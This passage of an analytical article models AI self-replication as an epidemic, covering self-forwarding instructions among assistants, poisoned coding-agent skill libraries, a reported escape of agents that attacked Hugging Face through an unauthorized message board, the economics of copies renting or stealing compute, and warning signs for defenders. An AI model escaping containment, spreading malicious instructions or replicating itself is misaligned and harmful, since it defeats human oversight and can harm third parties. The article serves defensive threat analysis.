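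Outbreaks from a single file often failed. In 36 smaller groups of three to 12 assistants, the file infected no GPT-5.6 Luna assistant in 20% of runs, and 43% of runs never reached a second generation. In a version where assistants had to reproduce the instruction without help from an outside server, infected assistants left it out of 32% of the files they wrote in the first generation and about 65% in the next two, so a model with a constant β would overestimate how far that version spreads.

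The researchers measured all these rates using instructions they had tuned for each model. Tuning took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so an untuned instruction would probably have a much lower R.

### A predicted R that failed

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, compared a predicted R with the growth that followed. They studied coding agents that save small programs, called skills, in a library and use old skills as patterns for new ones. An agent that reads a malicious skill may copy the harmful part into a new one. Here the infected individuals are skills, and the branching process gives

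R = c × q × φ,

where q is the number of times agents retrieve an infected skill per round, c is the chance that they copy it, and φ is the share of new skills that enter the next round's library. After the first round, the researchers removed the skills they had planted and followed the copies for five more rounds.

| Model | Predicted R | Observed growth per round | Final infection rate relative to the first |
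|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.33 | 1.145 | 1.97 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 6.55 | 0.983 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.457 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.44 | 1.035 | 1.19 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.78 | 0.496 | 0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 0.871 | 0.50 |

The model predicted growth in all six cases, but infections grew in only two. Part of the gap arises because growth was measured by the infection rate, the share of tasks that produced an infected skill, which can't exceed 100%. Qwen's rate started at about 35%, so it could not have grown by more than a factor of 1.24 per round over five rounds. That limit can't explain why infections declined in the other four cases.

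Wu and colleagues trace the steepest declines to q. They had measured it by adding one infected skill at a time to the original library, but in the real library many new skills competed for the five places in each agent's reading list. Infected skills written by DeepSeek and MiniMax never appeared there in 765 opportunities per model, although DeepSeek's were easy to retrieve when tested alone. In the four models whose infected skills did reappear, agents copied them at least as often as the planted ones, so a lower chance of copying does not explain the declines.

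The experiment also showed that the infection sustained itself with Qwen but depended on outside arrivals with DeepSeek. When the researchers put the planted skills back in every round, DeepSeek's infection rate levelled off at about 53%. When they didn't, it fell almost to zero. Qwen's rate reached about two thirds either way. Counting infected skills while the attacker was still active would have made the two models look much more alike than they were.

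### Which values the studies measured

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team at the Chinese company Tencent, proposes a next-generation matrix for agents that run different models. Each entry is the number of times an infected agent of one type hands its work to agents of another type, multiplied by the chance that the recipient adopts the unsafe behaviour. In this model, δ includes both self-correction and outside intervention.

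The experiments address only the chance of adoption. In 20 scenarios, four models took a harmful action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they took over another agent's unsafe work. If the second range were the chance of adoption, R would reach 1 with 1.05 to 2.5 hand-offs per infected agent. But the tests recorded only whether an agent carried out the harmful action, not whether it would pass the behaviour on. They also don't show how often unsafe behaviour starts by itself. If a model causes no harm in 20 normal tasks, its true rate could still be up to 14% per task.

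| Study | Contacts | Adoption | Removal | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Assumed | Measured | Assumed | Calculated |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Set by the simulated schedule | Measured | None | Counted from traced infections |
| Wu and colleagues, *EVOMAL* | Measured one skill at a time | Measured | Set by the experiment | Calculated, then compared with growth |
| Wu and colleagues, *Collective Loss of Control* | Unknown | Measured for harmful actions only | Unknown | Left for later experiments |

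None of the four studies fitted β and δ to the course of an outbreak, as Staniford fitted β for Code Red.

### Infection or a shared message board?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood, which found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

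These totals show that the agents had shared access and communicated extensively, but they fit several explanations of why so many joined. About 58% of the board's users took part, the same share that would be infected over the course of an SIR outbreak with R = 1.5 or at the endemic level of an SIS infection with R = 2.4. But about 700 agents would also have joined if every agent had read the same post and independently had a 58% chance of joining, with no transmission between participants.

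Wu and colleagues favour an epidemic explanation but say that the reported incidents do not establish it. How the agents first found the board is unclear. They may have used a hidden connection between test environments, received the same clues in their tasks, found the board independently or read about it on the public web. The Tencent team showed that such a connection is possible in principle. With the default settings of one public testing tool, a program in one environment could read data from another that was supposed to be separate. This was a different system from OpenAI's, and the researchers supplied the address.

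Records of which agents read which posts, and when, could help decide between the explanations. If participants recruited others, agents that had read their posts should be more likely to join than agents that hadn't, even among agents that had the same task and had been running for equally long. A slow start followed by rapid growth would be weaker evidence, because the agents might have started work at different times. The most informative comparison would be with agents given the same tasks but no access to the board. If a similar share of them had attempted the attack, the tasks or the model would be a more likely cause than contact between agents.

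## Copies that must obtain their own computing power

The Toronto worm ran on other people's machines, and self-forwarding instructions spread among agents that other people paid for. Both are examples of contact-driven reproduction, in which a replicator grows by taking over hosts it can reach. An AI agent could also grow by purchased reproduction, which means earning money, renting a computer and starting a copy on it. Purchased reproduction doesn't need vulnerable machines, but every copy has to pay for its own computing power.

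### A threshold in dollars

A copy's surplus is its daily income minus its daily running cost. Dividing the surplus by the cost of setting up another copy gives the number of new copies it can pay for per day, which takes the place of β. A copy lasts 1/δ days on average, so

R = (daily income − daily running cost) / (set-up cost × δ).

The set-up cost includes any deposit, the transfer of the model, and whatever the new copy spends before its first customer pays.

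In a hypothetical example, a copy earns $60 a day, costs $40 a day to run and lasts 30 days on average, and a new copy costs $400. The surplus of $20 a day pays for one new copy every 20 days, so R is 30/20 = 1.5. If the running cost rises to $50 a day, the surplus halves and R falls to 0.75. A 25% increase in running cost turns growth into decline because R depends on the difference between income and running cost, which is smaller than either.

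Covering the running cost is not enough to keep a population going. A copy that earns exactly what it spends has an R of zero, since it can never pay for a successor. At the threshold, income has to equal

running cost + set-up cost × δ,

which is $40 + $13.33 = $53.33 a day in the example. The extra $13.33 is the price of replacing copies that defenders shut down.

Growth is also slow compared with computer worms. At R = 1.5, the population in the example doubles about every 42 days, whereas the number of computers infected by Code Red doubled in less than half an hour.

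The formula assumes that copies can spend each other's savings. If each copy instead keeps its own money, and that money is lost when the copy is shut down, a copy must survive 20 days to afford its first successor. With a constant removal rate, only 51% of copies last that long, and the average copy produces 1.06 successors instead of 1.5. A population founded by one such copy would die out about 95% of the time. Pooling the money avoids this loss, but defenders could then freeze the shared account.

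### What takes the place of susceptible hosts

A worm slows down when it runs out of vulnerable machines, but copies that rent their computers are more likely to be slowed by a lack of customers. Suppose customers spend a total of $1 million a day on work that copies can do, and no copy can earn more than $60 a day. The population grows until competition pushes average income down to $53.33 a day, which happens at 18,750 copies. At that point, R is 1 and new copies balance removals, as in the endemic state of the SIS model.

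Defenders might see little effect from faster removal until just before they succeed, whereas an SIS infection would shrink gradually towards zero as removal approached the threshold. If defenders cut the average lifetime from 30 days to 21, the population falls by only about 10%, because the remaining copies have more customers each. If they cut it to 19 days, a copy needs $61 a day to sustain the population. No copy can earn that much, so the population dies out.

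Competition for scarce chips, whether among copies or from other customers, also lowers R by raising rents. In the example, an increase of one sixth in the running cost, from $40 to $46.67, would bring R down to 1.

Outside funds can sustain a population of copies below the threshold, just as a steady arrival of infected people can sustain an infection. If R is 0.75 and people launch ten copies a day with their own money, about 1,200 copies are running at any time.

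The copies also compete with ordinary companies, which can run the same open-weight models for the same customers. Nobody is trying to shut these companies down, so they don't have to replace their installations every month, and their costs are lower with the same technology. If competition between the companies drives the price of a day's work down to just above $40, they can stay in business, but a population of copies that needs $53.33 cannot.

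### Stolen computing as a mixed case

A copy on a hijacked machine doesn't pay for the computing power it uses there, so it can spend its income on renting capacity elsewhere. Crawley and Tanaka point to the precedent of cryptojacking, in which criminals break into computers and use them to mine cryptocurrency. A stolen key to a company's AI service would also give a copy free computing power until the company noticed the bill.

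A next-generation matrix can combine growth through rented machines with growth through stolen ones. In this invented example, a rented copy costs $50 to run. A copy on a stolen machine costs nothing to run but lasts only eight days on average. Either kind of copy earns $60 a day and breaks into one new machine every 100 days.

| | Caused by one rented copy | Caused by one copy on a stolen machine |
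|---|---|---|
| New rented copies | $10 × 30 days / $400 = 0.75 | $60 × 8 days / $400 = 1.2 |
| New copies on stolen machines | 0.01 × 30 days = 0.3 | 0.01 × 8 days = 0.08 |

R would be 0.75 with renting alone and 0.08 with theft alone. Together they give an R of 1.10, because the stolen machines subsidize the rented ones. Defenders could end the growth by preventing enough of the break-ins or by cutting off enough of the payments.

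### Copies that work together

The dollar threshold treats each copy as a separate business. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, copies can pool their efforts, so whether the population grows can depend on its size. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses population and ecosystem models from ecology to derive three indicators of AI risk.

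When N agents work independently, growth depends only on whether R is above 1. Each agent makes one attempt per time interval, which succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. If each agent has probability δ of being lost in the same interval, R is κq/δ. The population therefore grows only if q exceeds a critical success rate of δ/κ, which is the same for any population size.

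When the agents collaborate, all N of them work on one joint attempt per interval. It succeeds with probability p(N) and then adds κN agents, so the expected change is

N[κp(N) − δ].

The critical success rate is still δ/κ, but a larger group is more likely to reach it.

To estimate how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each small increase in search depth solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, so the failure rate falls exponentially with depth. The work required also grows exponentially with depth. If agents divide the search without duplicating each other's work, N agents do N times as much of it. Combining these assumptions gives

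1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref)·(N/N_ref)^(−γ),

where p_ref is the success rate of a tested group of N_ref agents. The exponent γ is the collaboration gain, for which Crawley and Tanaka use the symbol β. Doubling the group multiplies its failure rate by 2^(−γ).

Setting p(N) equal to the critical success rate, p_crit = δ/κ, gives the Allee threshold:

N_crit = N_ref·[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/γ).

In their illustration, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a joint success rate of 10%, while the critical rate is 20%. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so doubling the group reduces its failure rate by only 2.4%. The threshold is

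16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463.

R rises with the size of the population, although the individual agents are identical. It is 0.5 for 16 agents, 1 for 463, about 1.4 for 10,000 and 1.9 for a million. A population of 16 therefore declines and one above 463 grows, though growth is slow just above that threshold.

### How much the threshold moves

The collaboration gain appears as 1/γ in the formula's exponent, so small errors in it have large effects. The table changes one assumption at a time. Crawley and Tanaka calculated the last three rows, and the others follow from their formula.

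| Assumption | Population that grows |
|---|---|
| Original example | Above 463 |
| Collaboration gain halved, to 0.0175 | Above about 13,400 |
| Collaboration gain doubled, to 0.07 | Above about 86 |
| Removal rate δ raised by a quarter | Above about 2,900 |
| Removal rate δ lowered by a quarter | Above about 82 |
| Useful work proportional to N^0.72 instead of N | Above about 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above about 550 |
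| Useful work peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

The last two rows describe groups whose agents share a bottleneck, such as one coordinator, or get in each other's way. In both cases, a low enough collaboration gain removes the threshold, and populations of every size decline. This happens when the gain is below about 0.026 for levelling off and 0.033 for congestion, only slightly less than the 0.035 used in the example.

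Measuring the gain precisely enough to estimate the threshold would be difficult. With 64 agents, the three gains in the table would produce joint success rates of 12.2%, 14.3% and 18.3%. The first two gains imply thresholds that differ 29-fold, but telling them apart would take roughly 2,000 joint attempts.

The available data come from other tasks. OpenAI published results for one, four and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of writing working attacks on known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fitted the gain at each of five reasoning settings and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. In the illustration, these values would put the threshold from about 1,800 agents down to 88. The gain was higher on a test of difficult web searches, at 0.11 to 0.33. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and OpenAI gave no error estimates. Crawley and Tanaka treat the results as a consistency check and warn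 against extrapolating them. They also note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, far more than the 16 in its published security results.

Even if all the parameters were known, the averages would make growth look easier than it is, because agents that share one attempt succeed or fail together. The same problem arises in a population whose good and bad generations affect everyone at once. Suppose κ is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, so the critical success rate is 20%. A success then multiplies the population by 1.4, and a failure multiplies it by 0.9. At a 20% success rate, there are on average four failures for every success, and 1.4 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.92, so the population usually shrinks. To break even in the long run, the agents would need a success rate of about 24%, which raises the threshold from 463 agents to about 1,900.

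### If a joint success adds a fixed number of copies

A group of N agents makes one joint attempt in the time its members would make N separate attempts. Joint attempts are therefore worthwhile only if each success adds many more copies than an individual success would. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a joint success adds κN copies. They justify this with the example of a shared obstacle, where every member can set up new agents at the same time once the group has found a way past it.

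That is plausible if the agents find a flaw that many computers share, or a kind of work that many customers will pay for. It is less plausible if they break into one data centre or steal one sum of money, because the number of copies they can add depends on how much computing power or money they took.

If each success adds a fixed number of copies, A, the expected change per interval is

A·p(N) − δN.

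The success rate can't exceed 1, so the population can't remain above A/δ. With A = 100, δ = 0.1 and the success rates of the original example, 16 agents grow to about 170 and stay there, while a population of 463 shrinks. The original model predicted the opposite in both cases. Milder assumptions also rule out unlimited growth. If a success adds copies in proportion to N^0.9, for example, losses eventually exceed gains, however well the agents collaborate.

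Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that κ would have to fall if computing power, access keys or recruitable agents became scarce. Their model therefore describes how growth might start, but not how large a population could become.

### If larger populations are easier to detect

The model also holds the removal rate constant. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting it rise with population size, since more agents leave more traces. Even a small rise changes the result.

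In the original example, the population has to grow 29-fold to raise its success rate from 10% to 20%. If each doubling of the population also raises the removal rate by 5%, R peaks at about 0.91, when the population is roughly 80,000. R can reach 1 only if the removal rate rises by at most about 4.3% per doubling. Doubling the collaboration gain raises this limit to about 9%. Detection that improves slightly as the population grows would therefore cancel the Allee effect in this example.

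Removal can also become less effective as a population grows, because defenders have limited staff. Suppose that each copy starts 0.05 new copies a day, as in the first dollar example, and that defenders can find and shut down at most ten copies a day. They can shrink a population of 100, which adds only five copies a day, but a population of 300 adds 15 a day and keeps growing. The Allee threshold is therefore 200 copies, even though the copies don't cooperate.

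Which effect is stronger probably depends on how removal works. If a company can recognize every copy by the same pattern of activity, more copies give it more evidence, and one filter can remove them all. If investigators have to trace each rented machine through a different provider in a different country, more copies add to their backlog.

### Can copies earn enough?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, expects something like exponential growth if a GPU costs $1 an hour and an AI can continuously earn $1 an hour (*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, 2024). He thinks the number of copies would probably level off, but that they would still be hard to eliminate, since people could relaunch a downloaded model and agents could lie dormant on private computers. His condition is slightly too weak, because an AI that earns only what it spends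 on running has nothing left for new copies. With the other values from the first example, a copy would need to earn about $1.33 for every dollar it spends on running.

A copy's costs are easier to estimate than its income. Qwen3.5-122B, the open-weight model that agents installed in Air and colleagues' experiments, ran on two high-end GPUs. At Segerie's illustrative price of $1 per GPU-hour, that costs $48 a day. At $2 it costs $96, and a copy that earned $60 a day would lose money. Frontier models cost far more. According to the 2026 essay *The Next Ecology*, running one takes a GPU cluster worth something like a million dollars, which is too expensive even for agents willing to commit crimes. If copies bought such clusters and lost them after 30 days on average, replacing them would cost each copy about $33,000 a day. Renting would avoid the replacement cost, but the running cost would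 still be high.

Evidence on income is weaker. *The Next Ecology* says a model could plausibly earn enough from online jobs in a month to pay for its own subscription to an AI service. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and an agent that earned only that much could not fund a copy, so its R would be zero. The essay's stronger argument is that capable open-weight models will become cheaper to run, and it cites a forecast that self-replicating AI could plausibly become a threat by late 2027. Near the threshold, falling costs raise R disproportionately. In the first example, cutting the running cost by 20%, from $50 to $40, doubles R.

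Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, described a more detailed scenario in which self-replicating AIs appear in mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 copies by November. About 70% of them would be trying to earn money, partly because people would launch them with start-up funds and partly because copies that focus on income can pay for more copies. The scenario's start date has passed, and the mid-October press coverage of Anthropic's tests mentioned no such population.

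The scenario's growth also implies high earnings. To go from one copy to 100,000 in five months, the number of copies must double every nine days. With a set-up cost of $400 and a 30-day lifetime, each copy would need a surplus of $44 a day, more than twice the surplus in the first example. If people had paid for the first 1,000 copies, about $26 a day would be enough. Ånestrand expects bottlenecks to slow growth later.

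Competition is the strongest economic argument against such populations sustaining themselves. Companies can do any legal work that copies can do for a profit. They can use the same models, can often afford better ones, and don't lose their machines every month. The argument doesn't apply to fraud and extortion, where copies would compete with human criminals instead of companies, but those activities give police and payment companies a reason to look for them. Copies that run on stolen machines can undercut everyone because they don't pay for computing, so the argument doesn't apply to them either.

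Unreliable work reduces income further. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent's chance of completing a task halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, which he compared to the half-life of a radioactive substance. Suppose customers pay $40 for each hour a job would take a person, but only if the agent finishes it, and computing costs $10 for each of those hours. An agent with a five-hour half-life completes a quarter of its ten-hour jobs and breaks even on them. On 20-hour jobs it succeeds one time in 16, so it earns an average of $2.50 an hour and spends $10.

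Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data and found that an agent may become less likely to fail the longer it has kept going. Ord has accepted that this is probably right. With a typical value from Hamilton's fits, the same agent completes about 16% of 20-hour jobs and earns $6.40 an hour, which is better than Ord's original estimate implies but still a loss. An agent can avoid this problem by taking only short jobs, if it can find enough of them.

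Reproduction may be a long job, since a new copy needs working accounts, a way to receive payments and customers. Suppose this would take a person 160 hours, and the agent can complete 40-hour tasks half of the time. Under Hamilton's model, each attempt to set up a copy then has a 16% chance of success. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the average cost of a working copy rises from $400 to about $2,500, and R in the first example falls from 1.5 to 0.24. The number of copies would grow only if the agent could complete tasks of more than about 340 hours half of the time.

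In May 2026 the research organization METR put that measure at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. The measure doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, it would take two and a half years to reach 340 hours, or less if the faster growth since 2024 continues. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and AI agents may not improve as quickly at finding customers who will pay a stranger.

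## Warning signs before a population crosses the threshold

A self-copying population with R just below 1 may look harmless, because every outbreak still ends. Epidemiologists have tried to detect this from ordinary case counts. Near a threshold, a population takes longer to return to its usual level after a chance rise or fall, an effect called critical slowing down. A defender might therefore notice from slower recoveries that R is rising, without measuring β or δ.

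### Why disturbances last longer

The effect follows from the constant-rate model with steady introductions. If c infected hosts arrive from outside each day and R is below 1, the number of infected hosts fluctuates around an average of m = c/(δ − β). When chance pushes the number above m, the excess shrinks at a rate of δ − β, or δ(1 − R), a day. Over one mean infected lifetime, which is 1/δ days, it shrinks to a fraction

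e^(−(1 − R))

of its original size. This fraction is also the correlation between two counts taken one lifetime apart.

The variance, V, is the average squared distance from m. It shrinks at the rate 2(δ − β)V as disturbances fade, while each arrival, infection or removal changes the count by one and adds new variation. In a steady state the two effects balance:

2(δ − β)V = c + βm + δm.

Arrivals and new infections together equal removals, so c + βm = δm and the right-hand side is 2δm. Dividing gives

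V/m = δ/(δ − β) = 1/(1 − R).

With one arrival a day and infections that last ten days on average, the results are:

| R | Average number infected | Variance divided by mean | Correlation across one infected lifetime | Time for a disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.37 | 7 days |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 0.61 | 14 days |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5 | 0.82 | 35 days |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 69 days |
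| 0.95 | 200 | 20 | 0.95 | 139 days |

Doubling the number of introductions would double the average but leave the variance ratio and the correlation unchanged. In principle, these two measures can therefore distinguish a rising R from more frequent introductions, which the average alone cannot do. The fluctuations don't grow relative to the average, though. The standard deviation is 32% of the average in every row.

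### Tests on simulated epidemics

O'Regan and Drake (2013), in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence*, derived similar formulas for SIS and SIR models in which the infection rate changes slowly. They then tested whether an observer could have anticipated the crossing from the simulated case counts alone. The indicators predicted the elimination of a common disease very well, but the emergence of a new one was much harder to detect. The formulas assume bell-shaped fluctuations, which is reasonable when many people are infected but not when only a few are, as is usually the case before a disease emerges. According to *Forecasting infectious disease emergence subject to seasonal forcing*, variance was the best predictor of emergence in that study.

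In *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases*, Brett, Drake and Rohani (2017) instead used the model with introductions derived above, which counts individuals. They simulated an SIS infection among 1,000 people, with one introduction a week and infections that lasted a week on average, while R rose steadily from 0 to 2. Most indicators responded clearly before R reached 1, as long as the whole rise took more than ten years. But a single reading gave only a rough estimate of R. A variance of 40, for example, was compatible with any R from about 0.8 to 1.1. The variance ratio and the correlation peak near the threshold, so a high value doesn't show which side of it the population is on.

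Brett and colleagues also tested a more formal method, which fits one model with a constant R and another with a rising R to the data, then compares the fits. When R rose from 0 to 2 within 20 years and the method used at least 200 weeks of data at a time, it detected the rise before the threshold in more than 75% of simulations. It also sometimes gave false alarms when R was constant. Under standard statistical theory, a test that looks only for rises would have a false-alarm rate of about 8% with their criterion. At that rate, a defender watching 100 stable strains of malware would get about eight false alarms in each separate period.

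More complicated models give similar results. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* simulated a disease like measles in five models, the most detailed of which followed individual people. Vaccination fell from 92% to 70% over 15 years, and critical slowing down appeared before the disease returned.

### Records of real diseases

There is less evidence from real outbreaks. Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022) write in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* that few studies have demonstrated slowing down in disease data. The best result comes from Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, who trained an algorithm on simulated epidemics and applied it to real records. It predicted the return of mumps in England in the mid-2000s four years ahead.

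Mumps returned slowly, and the indicators rely on R changing slowly compared with the population's own fluctuations. When both happen at a similar speed, it is hard to tell them apart. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* questions whether the indicators could have predicted that wave, when R changed much faster. Outside epidemiology, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for honey bee colony collapse.

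A warning indicator's success on historical records can also be misleading. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings objected in 2012 that researchers often test indicators on records they chose because a transition had occurred. Boettiger's *Talking points* (2012) compares this to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court confuses the chance of the evidence if the accused is innocent with the chance that the accused is innocent given the evidence. Boettiger and Hastings found that indicators gave more false positives than usual in simulations of systems that had changed state purely by chance.

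Selecting only records that end in a large outbreak could produce misleading warning signs for malware too. In the example with R = 0.9, the average is 100 infected hosts, but chance alone pushes the number above 200 about 0.5% of the time. A researcher who collected only the records that ended above 200 would usually find a sustained climb beforehand, with growing variance and high correlation, although R had never changed. A fair test also needs records of populations that stayed below the threshold. Brett and Rohani's result for mumps shows that the method can detect a real return of the disease, but not how often it gives false alarms.

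Variance can also rise for other reasons, as Boettiger and Hastings point out in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). Suppose servers infect both servers and small devices, but devices infect nothing. If each infected server starts infecting ten devices instead of two, the total number of infections becomes larger and more variable, but R doesn't change, because it depends only on how servers infect one another. Looker, Rock and Dyson analyse this kind of false signal in general in *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* (2026) and show that recovery can slow down too. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (2019), Jäger and Füllsack identify classes of systems that always produce warning signals but never have a transition. The usual signals can also be absent before a collapse, even in fairly simple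 ecological models, as Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos found in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (2013).

### What monitoring software would require

No published study appears to have tested these indicators on malware records or on AI agents that copy themselves. In the nearest application, *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated communities of 25 AI agents that worked in shared factories. Agents that ran out of resources disappeared, and agents with enough could use them to add new agents. The study used the population's average change at each size to estimate a stable level and a lower tipping point below which the community tended to collapse. The gap between them was 19.0 agents in the original setting and 5.4 when the agents were told to reject benevolence. The study also analyzes critical slowing down, but in the collapse of an established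 population rather than the growth of a small one, and it doesn't estimate R.

To use the indicators on a replicator, defenders would need a long record of small outbreaks while R changed slowly. In Brett and colleagues' simulations, ten years was about 520 times the length of an infection. A record of the same relative length would take 14 years to collect if infections lasted ten days, but only about three weeks if they lasted an hour. The method therefore suits fast replicators better, provided that they keep arriving and dying out for weeks before they cross the threshold.

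The share of infections that get reported would also have to stay stable. Suppose R is 0.9 and each infected host has a 10% chance of appearing in a given day's count. The variance-to-mean ratio of the reported counts is then 1.9 instead of 10, which would give an estimated R of about 0.5. If better detection raised the chance to 50%, the ratio would rise to 5.5 and the estimate to about 0.8, even though R had not changed. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) describes a related problem for human disease.

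Brett and colleagues suggest checking both the average count and the correlation. Better reporting should raise only the average, so a rise in both is stronger evidence that R is rising. This check works if defenders already find most infections. It fails if they find few, because missed infections add noise that hides the correlation, and better reporting then raises the correlation too. In the reporting example, it would raise the correlation across one infected lifetime from 0.48 to 0.82.

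Checking both the variance ratio and the correlation is more useful when replicators arrive in batches. If an attacker releases 17 copies at a time and R is 0.5, the variance ratio is 10, the same as for single arrivals at R = 0.9. But batching leaves the correlation at 0.61, which shows that R is below 0.9.

### Estimating R from chain sizes

If defenders can trace each infection back to an introduction, they can estimate R more directly. As with the IBM incidents, the average chain size below the threshold gives

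R = 1 − (number of introductions)/(total infections).

The total includes the first infection in each chain. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, showed how to also estimate the dispersion parameter k from chain sizes, without knowing exactly who infected whom.

The number of chains needed depends on how unevenly hosts spread the infection. To estimate R with a standard error of 0.05 when its true value is 0.9, defenders would need roughly 36 chains if new infections per host follow a Poisson distribution, 68 in the constant-rate model, and 360 if they follow a negative binomial distribution with k = 0.1.

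Chain sizes give a much more precise estimate of R than the variance does. In the constant-rate model at R = 0.9, with one introduction a day, a year of complete chains gives an estimate of R with a standard error of about 0.02. If infections last ten days, matching that precision from the variance ratio alone would take more than ten years of daily counts, because consecutive counts are strongly correlated.

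Brett and colleagues note that separate outbreaks can be hard to tell apart. If investigators mistakenly combine chains in pairs when R is 0.8, the average chain size doubles from five to ten and the estimate of R rises to 0.9. If they miss a link in every chain and count each one as two, the estimate falls to 0.6. Very small chains are also the easiest to overlook, and missing them makes the average too high.

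Another error is to leave out chains that are still growing, which can hide the fact that R has passed 1. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* adjusts its estimate for clusters that might still have been growing when the data ended. In the constant-rate model, chains that die out at R = 1.25 have exactly the same distribution of sizes as chains at R = 0.8. But at R = 1.25, one introduction in five starts an outbreak that doesn't die out, and a record of finished chains omits these outbreaks.

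### Crossing without a gradual approach

All of these methods describe past conditions, so they can't warn of a sudden jump. Over three Claude releases, the success rate in Air and colleagues' replication tests rose from 6% to 16% and then to 81%. If every copy made five attempts and succeeded as often as the original, R would be 0.3, then 0.8, then about 4. R would stay constant between releases, so case counts wouldn't show that the next model was going to cross the threshold, but a laboratory test of that model could.

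A newly discovered vulnerability can have the same effect. If it makes five times as many hosts susceptible overnight, an R of 0.3 becomes 1.5. If somebody writes a new worm to exploit it, defenders have no earlier outbreaks of that worm to study.

Even a gradual change can push a population across the threshold too fast for warning signs to appear. In the earlier example of copies that rent their own computers, R is 0.5 when the running cost is $53.33 a day and reaches 1 when it is $46.67. If computing costs fell by 40% a year, R would go from 0.5 to 1 in about three months. At R = 0.9, a disturbance in this population takes about seven months to halve, so slowing down would have almost no time to appear in the counts.

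Defenders may still have some time after R passes 1, because many introductions die out by chance. *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence* studies this delay, which depends on how often introductions occur and how fast R is rising. In the constant-rate model at R = 1.1, with one introduction a month, a lasting outbreak would take an average of 11 months to begin. During that time, defenders might see from chain sizes that R is close to 1, but with so few chains they would have difficulty telling 1.1 from 0.9.

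If copies cooperate, a population can also cross an Allee threshold without any change in conditions. In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, groups of 16 agents have an R of 0.5 and groups above 463 grow. Years of records from small groups would show short chains and disturbances that fade quickly, so R would appear to be safely below 1. Yet if someone launched 500 copies at once, the population would be expected to grow. A small group could also grow past the threshold through an unlikely run of successes. Boettiger and Hastings's later paper on transitions caused by chance is titled *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, as Boettiger notes in *prosecutors fallacy*, the published code for their work. To anticipate either kind of crossing, defenders would need to know how R changes with group size and how many copies someone could launch at once.
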